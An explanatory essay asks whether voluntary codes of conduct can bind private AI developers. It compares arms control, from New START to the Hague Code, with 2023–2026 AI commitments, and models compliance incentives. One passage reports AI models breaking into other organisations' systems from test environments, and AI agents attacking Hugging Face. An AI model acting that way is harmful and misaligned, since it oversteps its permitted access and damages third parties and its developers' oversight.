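# Can codes of conduct govern private developers of dual-use AI?

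## How arms control moved from counting weapons to setting norms

Arms control is restraint that rivals accept on their weapons, or on what they do with them, to make war between them less likely. For most of the nuclear age, it meant numerical limits, which a country broke by having more weapons than allowed. From 1969, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened their first talks on limiting strategic arms, negotiators argued over how many missiles, bombers and warheads each side could keep.

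In newer fields, such as cyberspace, outer space and artificial intelligence (AI), governments have turned more to norms, or shared expectations about how an actor should behave. Governments write some norms into law and leave others informal. A code of conduct is a written set of norms that its signatories (the states or firms that have formally accepted it) say they will follow. The code itself carries no legal penalty. AI is an awkward case for such codes because it is dual-use (useful for peaceful purposes and for harmful or military ones) and private firms build the most capable systems. Understanding what counting weapons did well, and why governments moved away from it, makes it easier to judge whether a code can govern these firms.

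### What it takes to count weapons

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, bound the United States and Russia from February 2011 to February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says the last cap was meant to stop either country from holding spare launchers that would let it quickly expand its deployed force.

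The two governments had seven years to meet these limits. According to U.S. State Department figures from the March 2012 data exchange, the United States had 1,737 warheads and 1,040 launchers and bombers, while Russia had 1,492 and 881. A year into the treaty, both countries were over the cap of 800 launchers and bombers, and the United States was also over the warhead cap, but neither was in breach.

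The two sides used several kinds of evidence to check the totals. They exchanged data on their forces every six months. Between exchanges, they notified each other of movements, launches and changes, and had sent more than 2,200 of these notifications by 2012. Each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other intelligence systems that the other used for monitoring. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, which the U.S. State Department breaks down as ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

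Inspections of deployed missiles worked by sampling. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host gave inspectors a list of the number of warheads on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. One missile per visit is a small sample, but the host could not know which one the inspectors would pick. Suppose, for illustration, that one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead. With ten random picks in a year, inspectors would detect the cheating with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

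All of this depended on the weapons being easy to monitor. Only two states owned them, and each government controlled every item on its own list. Inspections had to cover only 35 Russian sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The weapons were also large and slow to build. Christopher Ford, then the US official in charge of arms control policy, added in his 2019 speech *Rules, Norms, and Community* that states guard such missiles jealously and often parade them in public. Even under these conditions, the definitions did not cover every new weapon. Ford said that two of Russia's new delivery systems were likely to fall under New START and three were not, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

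### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped first. The United States and Russia agreed to halt them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused when the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the caps but stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own in response. The two governments also disagreed on whether a party could suspend the treaty at all. *End of New START* (Sokov, 2026) recounts that the United States pointed to the lack of any provision for suspension in the text, while Russia relied on the general law of treaties, which it read as allowing suspension unless a treaty forbids it.

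Sokov dates the most serious damage to that spring, three years before the treaty lapsed, and later American findings support him. US officials detected no large breach of the caps. But NTI notes that in three consecutive annual reports they could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, and for 2024 they judged that Russia "may have exceeded" it by a small number during parts of the year. A numerical limit is supposed to prevent this kind of doubt. The Federation of American Scientists draws a more hopeful lesson from the same judgement. American intelligence reached it without inspectors on the ground, so remote monitoring can evidently detect a good deal.

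*Nukes Without Limits?* (Dumbacher, 2026) reports how Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, thought this kind of uncertainty would affect military planning. Without inspections, he expected intelligence estimates to widen from a narrow figure into a range, and cautious commanders to ask for more weapons to cover the top of it. On this view, counting weapons mattered as much for the knowledge it gave each side as for the ceiling itself.

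New START allowed one five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's caps for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' strategic arsenals.

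Treaties that count weapons broke down for political reasons, even though missiles in silos could still be counted. Russia withdrew from inspections over Ukraine. US officials increasingly objected to a deal that left out China, and China refuses numerical limits because it regards its arsenal as far too small to compare with those of the United States and Russia. Sokov adds that New START was a stopgap from the start, because its negotiators hurried to restore verification after an earlier treaty lapsed and left the harder subjects for a successor treaty that was never concluded.

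### The case for norms

Ford's speech is mainly about technologies for which the method fails by its own standards. He distinguished two kinds of arms control. Regulatory arms control, as he called it, draws a clear line between legal and illegal, applies to states, and is meant to restrict the availability of certain things. Normative arms control sets expectations about how people use a tool and the effects of that use, and it can include any party with a stake, whether or not that party is a state.

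Ford's main example of something that regulation cannot control was cyber weapons. A cyber weapon is often only software, so a company or a criminal can hold it as easily as an army can, and anyone can copy it and send it anywhere. Its owner hides it until use, because disclosure would reveal the weakness it exploits. So no government could provide a complete list even if it wanted to, and inspectors would not know where to look. Ford also expected any agreement on particular tools to be out of date almost as soon as it was signed.

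He briefly extended the argument to AI, for the somewhat different reason that AI was too vaguely defined and changing too fast for hard rules. This claim is weaker than the one about cyber weapons. Supporters of compute thresholds, which are rules that apply once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, think AI does have something that can be counted.

In cyberspace, the normative approach produced a list of things states should not do. In 2013, a United Nations group of government experts agreed that international law applies there. In 2015, a group from 20 states recommended voluntary norms for peacetime. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and they should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or interfere with its computer emergency teams. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by these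 recommendations. None of them refers to specific software, so a new kind of attack does not make them obsolete.

Arms control in outer space also shifted towards norms. A treaty already forbade states to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but most space technology is dual-use, and Ford thought further bans too hard to verify. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a British-sponsored resolution on norms of responsible behaviour in space. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, group it with similar initiatives, including an American declaration on the military use of AI that almost 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2023. They call this trend a behavioural turn and propose to build on it.

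Kühn and Williams propose behavioural arms control, which is informal restraint on actions that could set off or escalate a conflict, rather than on the size of arsenals. It rests on three ideas. Informality means that states act through joint or unilateral declarations, with no treaty to ratify and no organisation to run the arrangement. Responsibility means that the restraint applies to conduct, such as where a military holds its exercises or whether it would attack an early-warning satellite in a crisis. Multidimensionality means including more countries, above all China, and technologies beyond nuclear weapons.

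They concede the problem that somebody has to decide what counts as responsible. The initiatives they list came mostly from the United States and its allies. They also cite research finding that informal institutions constrain the powerful less than formal ones do, and that the powerful therefore tend to prefer informal ones. Part of their answer is that Washington wants support from countries in the Global South, which gives those countries the bargaining power to demand a say in the definition.

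There is a deeper disagreement over when norms can be expected to work. Ford imagined a scale from lawless rivalry to something like a family. Treaties with inspections sit towards the rivalry end because they are designed for parties that distrust each other. Norms need more fellow feeling, because a state follows them only if it wants to be the sort of state that does. If it breaks them, other states decide separately how to punish it, for instance with sanctions. By that reasoning, norms should work worst between enemies. But Kühn and Williams recommend them for two rivals, the United States and China, and Sokov observes that states have negotiated confidence-building measures even in very hostile periods, such as the early 1980s, because these measures do not require them to change their forces.

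Both can be right, since getting an adversary to sign an agreement is a different problem from getting it to comply. An adversary will readily make a promise that requires little of it. Whether it keeps that promise once doing so becomes a burden depends on the community that Ford thought was missing. Of the two countries that mattered most, he thought Russia cheated on the rules it had accepted and China had so far rejected both rules and norms.

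### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation is a good case for studying what a code delivers because it has a text, many members and more than twenty years of history. States adopted it in November 2002, and it grew out of discussions in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their missile export controls. Any state may subscribe to the code.

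The Code's promises fall into two groups of very different quality. In one, according to the text reproduced in SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), subscribers resolve to show "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings "where possible". A state could probably reconcile any missile programme with those words. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2024) acknowledges in its introduction for governments that the Code does not prohibit any state from having missiles or call for any missiles to be destroyed.

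The promises about information are more specific. Each subscriber agrees to file a yearly outline of its missile and space-launch policies, to report the number and general class of missiles it launched in the past year, and to notify the others before each launch or test flight. A notification should give the class of missile, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. Advance notice makes a government less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

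The Code has no mechanism for verifying any of this. The declarations go onto a restricted website that Austria runs, and Brockmann and Héau point out in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that even the rate at which states file them is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many subscribers file declarations, the one thing they have clearly promised to do. Subscribers take all decisions by consensus, which makes the Code hard to amend. Several states have argued unsuccessfully for extending it to cruise missiles and for defining which activities require a notification.

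The Code's membership grew from 93 states at the start to 143 by early 2023, but Brockmann and Héau conclude that its effect in curbing missiles is "difficult to discern". The number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, but many states were simply retiring old Soviet-era stock. Over the same years, the number of missile types in service rose, and cruise missiles, which the Code does not cover, spread from 3 states to at least 25. These trends are roughly what one would expect if the Code had no effect on what states build, but they do not prove that it had none, because nobody knows how many missiles there would have been without it.

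One point in the Code's favour is that its subscribers kept exchanging information, including about missile tests, even after their annual meeting in May 2022 broke up early over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. New START's data exchange stopped during the same war. The Code's exchange probably lasted because it required less of its members. A launch notice reveals little and takes almost no effort, while New START had required Russia to open its nuclear bases to American officers.

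### How complete the shift was

Hardly anyone who argues for norms wants them to replace limits. Ford called the two approaches complementary and said Washington still sought a nuclear treaty with both Russia and China. He also denied that norms are simply laws at an early stage, although he allowed that they might sometimes become law. Kühn and Williams hope they will, and see informal restraint as a bridge until limits on specific weapons become possible again.

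The categories also overlap in practice. Kühn and Williams use the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives as their model of informality. In these, Washington and Moscow each reduced the number of their short-range nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War without a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which Ford classed as normative, has no legal force but does set a numerical threshold. Its members start from a strong presumption against exporting any system that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

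The United States and the Soviet Union were already setting norms while they were counting weapons. In 1972, the year they first limited their strategic arms, they also agreed on rules for how their warships should behave at sea, and in 1988 they agreed to give notice of missile launches. Their best-known shared sentence about nuclear war also dates from this period. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces it to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and the 1985 joint US-Soviet statement.

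Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping used that sentence again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. In Global Times' *Full text* (2026) of the declaration, the nuclear passage is two sentences long and comes last of four points, after one on refined petroleum supplies.

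Trump went into the summit wanting to discuss weapons numbers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that he told Xi and Putin their three countries were uniquely placed to discuss reducing the world's stock of nuclear weapons. Nine months after New START lapsed, Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported no agreed successor that included China. The largest nuclear powers therefore still had the norm after the limits expired. They had held it alongside the limits for forty years, so it is difficult to read the Shenzhen summit as a choice of norms over limits.

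### Norms for states, models from firms

Trump also said at Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI. But non-state developers, meaning companies, universities and other private bodies, build most AI systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and alter.

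The norms described so far reach private developers only indirectly, through states. The 2015 cyber norms cover what states should do about wrongful acts on their territory, and states file the launch notices under the Hague Code. Kühn and Williams use wider participation to mean participation by more countries. Ford did say that norms can admit any stakeholder, and he mentioned commercial space companies as a source of good practice and export-control lists as a guide for private exporters. But he explains compliance by the value states place on their standing among other states. A company has competitors and shareholders, and it may have to choose between keeping a promise and releasing a product first.

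Some AI firms have since signed commitments themselves, most prominently the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. These signatures at least identify who made the promise, but the people who download and alter an open-weight model after its release have not signed anything.

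## The case that codes of conduct can govern AI developers

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI developers signed several commitments. The most hopeful view is that these can govern the firms without legislation. Donald Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation, takes roughly this position, as do some of the executives who signed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, offers a longer and more guarded defence.

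The first argument for codes is that governments and firms can write one in weeks, while a statute usually takes years. The people who understand the systems best can help write the code. Because a code describes conduct, it should still apply after the technology has changed. So few firms work at the frontier that they can monitor one another, which may partly make up for the lack of inspectors.

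### What the developers have signed

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the 16th in July 2024.

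The firms made eight commitments. They would have both staff and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from thieves and insiders, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish what each model can and cannot do, study social risks such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The last commitment was easy to make because the firms hoped to sell such systems anyway. *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, noted that the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available.

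The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, from finding and reducing risks throughout a model's life to protecting personal data. The code applies to any such organisation, including universities and public bodies, so it has no fixed list of signatories. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has published voluntary reports from developers on how they apply the code.

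Sixteen firms accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They came from more countries than the firms on the first White House list, and included Zhipu AI of China as well as firms from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each firm's main promise was to publish a safety framework, its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

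A safety framework is a set of conditional promises. The developer names the severe harms it worries about, such as help with making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each, the point at which it would consider the risk intolerable without further safeguards. It then explains how it will test whether a model is near the threshold and which safeguards it will add. Under the Seoul text, a firm that cannot keep the risk below its threshold promises not to develop or deploy the model. This is demanding on paper, but each firm chooses its own thresholds and does its own testing.

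Six firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is simply the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The text fills about a page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

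1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
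4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The Accord contains no penalty for ignoring any of this. It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they accepted that governments might eventually turn the four layers into law.

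The companies agreed to deadlines when they met Trump's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how it will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each firm also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. This commitment is looser than the others, because a firm whose committee met in March could say that it had aimed for January.

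| Code | Who signed | What they promise | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 firms at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments, including tests before release, security for model weights and labels on AI-generated content | No penalty |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | No fixed list; any developer may follow it | Eleven actions on managing risk, security and openness | No penalty; the OECD publishes voluntary reports |
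| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 firms at first, including one from China | A published safety framework, and no deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the firm's threshold | No penalty |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee, with dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | No penalty; auditors report to the firm's own board |

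The European Union's Code of Practice is missing from the table because it has a statute behind it.

### Why a code might suit this industry

The Accord came about quickly. In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for developers to slow down until safeguards caught up. Executives of six firms signed the Accord about two weeks later. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports how Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, explained why Congress had no bill ready. He said technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, and that consensus was elusive.

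Mascellino links the Accord's wording on hacking to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. A legislature would have struggled to write a rule about a problem within weeks of learning about it.

However, some of this speed came from leaving details unsettled. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) wrote in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* on the day of the signing that the accord's scope and enforcement were still unclear. The companies and the task force needed another nine weeks to agree on dates, and the minimum standards are due four months after the signing. Four months is still fast, but it is a fairer figure to compare with the time it takes to pass a law.

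The second advantage of codes of conduct is that they can draw on developers' expertise. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company leaders drafted the list of principles themselves. Trump put the reason bluntly, telling reporters that the models were very complex and very hard for an outsider to get into. The Cato Institute makes a more careful argument, in which the developer has to show that its process for reducing risk is sound and a specialised auditor then examines that claim. The developer chooses the auditor, and the auditor needs no government licence. Cato considers this a strength because it thinks government licensing tends to go wrong.

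The obvious worry is that the people who know most about the models also gain most from a lenient code of conduct. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, paraphrased the Accord as an agreement by the firms to avoid regulation, give the public no voice and ask for trust, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Cato, from the other side of politics, makes the related complaint that small developers had no say in rules that may one day apply to them.

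Like the norms for cyberspace, the Accord should also be slow to go out of date. It doesn't mention model size or computing power, and its expectation that models should not break into other systems applies equally to a model ten times larger or one trained by a wholly new method. The Hiroshima code's drafters called it a living document and expected to revise it. The drawback of the Accord's general wording is that the signatories have to keep deciding, at their regular meetings, what it means for each new system.

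The last advantage is the small number of firms. Trump said the six companies are "really going to be policing each other," and the claim has some merit. The Hague Code has more than 140 subscribers, few of which could follow what all the others do. Frontier developers, by contrast, hire from the same pool of researchers and study each other's products closely, and each would benefit from a rival's embarrassment. To use invented figures, if each of five rivals had an independent 7% chance of noticing a breach by the sixth, the probability that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

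There is little sign so far that rivals expose breaches. The incidents that Mascellino lists became public because the companies whose models misbehaved disclosed them. Those firms' candour is encouraging, at least in those cases, but it does not show that rivals would catch a firm that chose not to disclose.

### How a promise without a penalty could bind

A firm may keep a promise out of conviction, and some of the people who run AI companies probably would. The more interesting claim is that a firm that cares only about money could still find it worthwhile. A simple inequality gives the conditions. The firm complies when

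g ≤ p(L + F)

where g is what it gains by breaking the code, p is the probability that others detect the breach, L is what it then loses at once, and F is the future value of the good standing that it forfeits. The left side is the temptation. The right side is the expected cost of giving in, since the firm loses L and F only if someone finds out.

For example, suppose p is 0.3, L is $300 million and F is $500 million. The expected cost of a breach is then 0.3 × ($300 million + $500 million) = $240 million. A firm that could gain $200 million by skipping a safety test would run the test, but one that could gain $400 million would skip it. To deter the second firm with the same losses, the chance of detection would have to rise to at least 0.5.

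So a code without fines can still bind developers if breaking it leads to other losses. L can include lost customers, resignations and lawsuits. Trump made a similar point when he said that the firms themselves were at stake if something went wrong. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over an attack its AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share offering prospectus. These risks exist without the Accord, but a signed promise could make a plaintiff's case easier. Cato suggests that a court could use the audited controls to tell a reckless developer from one that had a true accident.

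Cato also sees a possible public enforcer in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Some commentators think the FTC could punish a firm that breaks a public commitment. That would add to L without a new statute. But when Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC.

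A vague threat of government action can be a weak deterrent. Cato complains that the Accord sets no limit on what the executive branch may do to a firm, and cites export controls on Anthropic's models as an example of a de facto market ban. Wide discretion increases what a firm could lose, but deterrence depends on how much worse the government treats a firm that breaks the code than one that keeps it. If officials might punish a compliant firm as well, that difference shrinks and so does the reason to comply.

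F is harder to measure and probably matters more. A firm in good standing helps to write the next set of standards, and officials and business customers trust it with sensitive work. The industry as a whole may also be able to hold off stricter laws. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes federal lawmakers preparing for new AI safety debates in the incoming Democrat-led Congress. The prospect of these debates makes good behaviour more valuable now. Since a scandal at one firm could bring regulation on all six, each has a reason to care what the others do. Each may also be tempted to leave restraint to its rivals, because it bears only part of the damage when the industry's reputation suffers.

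F depends on how far ahead the firm looks. Suppose good standing is worth 50 million dollars a year and the firm discounts future income at 10% a year. If it expects that income to continue indefinitely, F is 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500, the figure used above. If it thinks the race for the most capable AI will be over in two years, and that nobody will care about its reputation afterwards, F is only about 87. The expected cost of a breach then falls from 240 to about 116, so a firm that could gain 200 from a breach, and previously complied, now breaks its promise. Concern for reputation is therefore less likely to hold developers to a code if they believe that AI will soon transform the economy, at least if they also expect that the winner's former peers will be unable to punish it.

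The people who draft codes can influence the other terms, as another agreement from the same autumn shows. On 9 November 2026, six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut systems down. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a public repository, in a standard format, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. If the signatories carry out the last two measures, the probability of detection, p, should rise for the firms concerned. The Paris Call has no penalty either, but with L at 300 million and F at 500 million, each extra ten percentage points of detection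 adds 80 million to the expected cost of a breach.

### Vague wording

The inequality depends on people being able to recognise a breach, and much of the criticism of the Accord is that they could not. Nautilus quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who objected that AI firms may define safety on their own terms. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, pointed out that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or propose a way to measure them.

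Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes the Accord's main sentence, which says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The author argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever show that a firm had violated them. The author used to negotiate agreements with companies for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

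A vague code lowers p, the chance that a breach is recognised. If outsiders have a 0.3 chance of discovering what a firm did, but half the time the firm can plausibly argue that the code allowed it, p is only 0.15. The expected loss from a breach then falls from 240 to 120, so breaching the code for a gain of 200 becomes worthwhile.

Supporters can reply that this reading is too harsh. Under the Accord's closing lines, the companies are "committed" to carrying out the controls and audits, whether or not a law requires it. The December dates then made some of the general wording checkable, since a journalist can ask after 31 December whether a company has an external auditor. Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start and expects more to follow. The firms can also use their regular meetings to define their terms.

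The reply works for the parts of the Accord that concern procedure. It works less well for the controls themselves, because a firm can meet every deadline with a weak internal team and a lenient auditor. The history of these codes also only partly supports the idea that they start vague and become precise. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the Accord is less detailed than the 2023 commitments from three years earlier. But the Accord does include an auditor of the firm's controls and a board committee, which those commitments lacked.

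### Competition between the signatories

Competition increases g because, when several firms are closely matched, a month saved on testing can decide who releases first, and the reward for being first may be very large. Homeland Security News Wire considers the failure to address this the Accord's most important omission, since nothing in the Accord changes the commercial incentive to keep developing more advanced AI. Marcus noted that the Accord doesn't mention the slowdown Amodei had called for two weeks earlier. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

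A firm's gain from breaking a code depends partly on what its rivals do, so a promise that all developers make at once could change the temptation for each. Amodei made this argument when he said that the companies all needed to work together. So did Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, when he said that developers were "moving together as one". His remark, which also denied any conflict between innovation and safety, is hard to believe as a description of the industry.

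Suppose a firm would gain 200 from breaching the code while its rivals comply, but 400 if they are breaching it too, because complying would then leave it far behind. If the expected loss from a breach is 240, each firm does best by doing what it expects the others to do, so either widespread compliance or widespread cheating can last. A public signing with shared deadlines could move the group from cheating to compliance without any penalty, by changing what each firm expects of the others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei's essay in September by agreeing with it and committing OpenAI to embedded outside evaluators, which is at least consistent with firms being willing to restrain themselves if others do.

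The argument fails if developers value pulling ahead more than they fear falling behind. A firm that cuts corners while its rivals are careful gains a lead, whereas one that cuts corners alongside everyone else only keeps pace. If the lead is worth 400 and keeping pace is worth 200, a firm has the strongest reason to cheat when its rivals comply, so universal compliance breaks down. Developers' public statements mostly express fear of falling behind, but chief executives would say this whichever motive was stronger. A code helps more in an industry of firms worried about falling behind than in one where each expects the winner to take everything.

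### Firms that never sign

A firm that hasn't signed a code can still lose customers or face a lawsuit after an accident, but it doesn't risk a reputation for keeping its word, because it made no promise. It may also hurt the signatories by taking the business they give up to follow the code.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Paris Call has different gaps. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed it as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments,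 as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both.

Defenders of codes can say that membership tends to grow and that the texts overlap. The 2023 White House list more than doubled in a year, and the Paris Call remains open to new signatories. Microsoft stayed out of the Accord but signed the Paris Call. In December it joined Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and others in the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted these ten principles after King Charles III invited developers and others to Scotland, and that negotiations took about two months.

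This partly answers the objection for the large Western firms, most of which have now signed at least one code. But the codes contain different kinds of promises. The Dumfries principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control, and LaCasse adds that nobody is sure whether they bind anyone. A firm that signs them commits to much less than one that must hire an auditor by a set date. Overlapping codes also let each developer choose the promises that suit it.

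Cato favors the Accord but concedes that new developers are the harder case. Today's leaders may not be tomorrow's, and a new frontier lab could decline to follow the standard. Cato's best answer is that courts might come to treat the Accord as industry custom and hold all developers to it, including those that haven't signed. It concedes that this would require litigation and could be slow. It would also require a court with jurisdiction over the developer, which an American court may not have over a firm in China.

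The signatories could reach some newcomers sooner through what they sell. Many developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could in principle make accepting the same controls a condition of sale, even for firms that never signed the code. However, the Accord's four layers concern each company's own models and include no such condition. Nvidia would also have to be willing to turn away customers, who might then buy from a competitor.

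## The case that codes bind firms only when law stands behind them

A law applies to a firm whether or not the firm has signed anything. Partly for that reason, many people see a code of conduct as a first draft of legislation. Firms find out what they can promise, and a legislature then makes the promise compulsory. People who hold this view may think well of codes, but they doubt that a firm will keep an expensive promise unless a regulator or court can force it to.

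In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of other attorneys general urged Congress to immediately regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI called for mandatory national rules the same month, though it may have very different laws in mind than the attorneys general do. Even the White House Accord, which Trump presented as self-policing, allows for governments to write its four layers into law later.

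A norm can become binding on a private firm in several ways. Some require a new AI statute, while others rely on law much older than the AI industry.

### Treaties that oblige states to legislate

Treaties bind states, so they can control private conduct only through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to prohibit people and companies under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to make such acts a crime. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is looser and requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prevent such weapons on its territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state, whatever treaties it has joined, to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

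National prosecutors therefore enforce the treaty's ban against private people, and national courts decide how far it extends. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a Pennsylvania microbiologist under the American statute that implements the chemical convention. She had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant the statute to cover a local assault.

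Resolution 1540 doesn't bind firms in practice if their state passes no law or doesn't enforce the one it has. The committee that oversees the resolution collects reports from governments and helps them draft laws, but it cannot punish governments that fail to act.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights. It requires its members to address risks from private developers, but each member can do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking other measures. The weapons treaties would cover someone who used an AI model to make a nerve agent, but probably not the model's developer. Under the chemical convention, whether a dual-use chemical is prohibited depends on the purpose a person has for it, and the developer did not intend to make a weapon.

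### Broken promises as deception

In the United States, a company can get into legal trouble for a false public statement even if no law required it to make the statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer could therefore get into trouble if it voluntarily promised customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then released one that nobody outside had tested.

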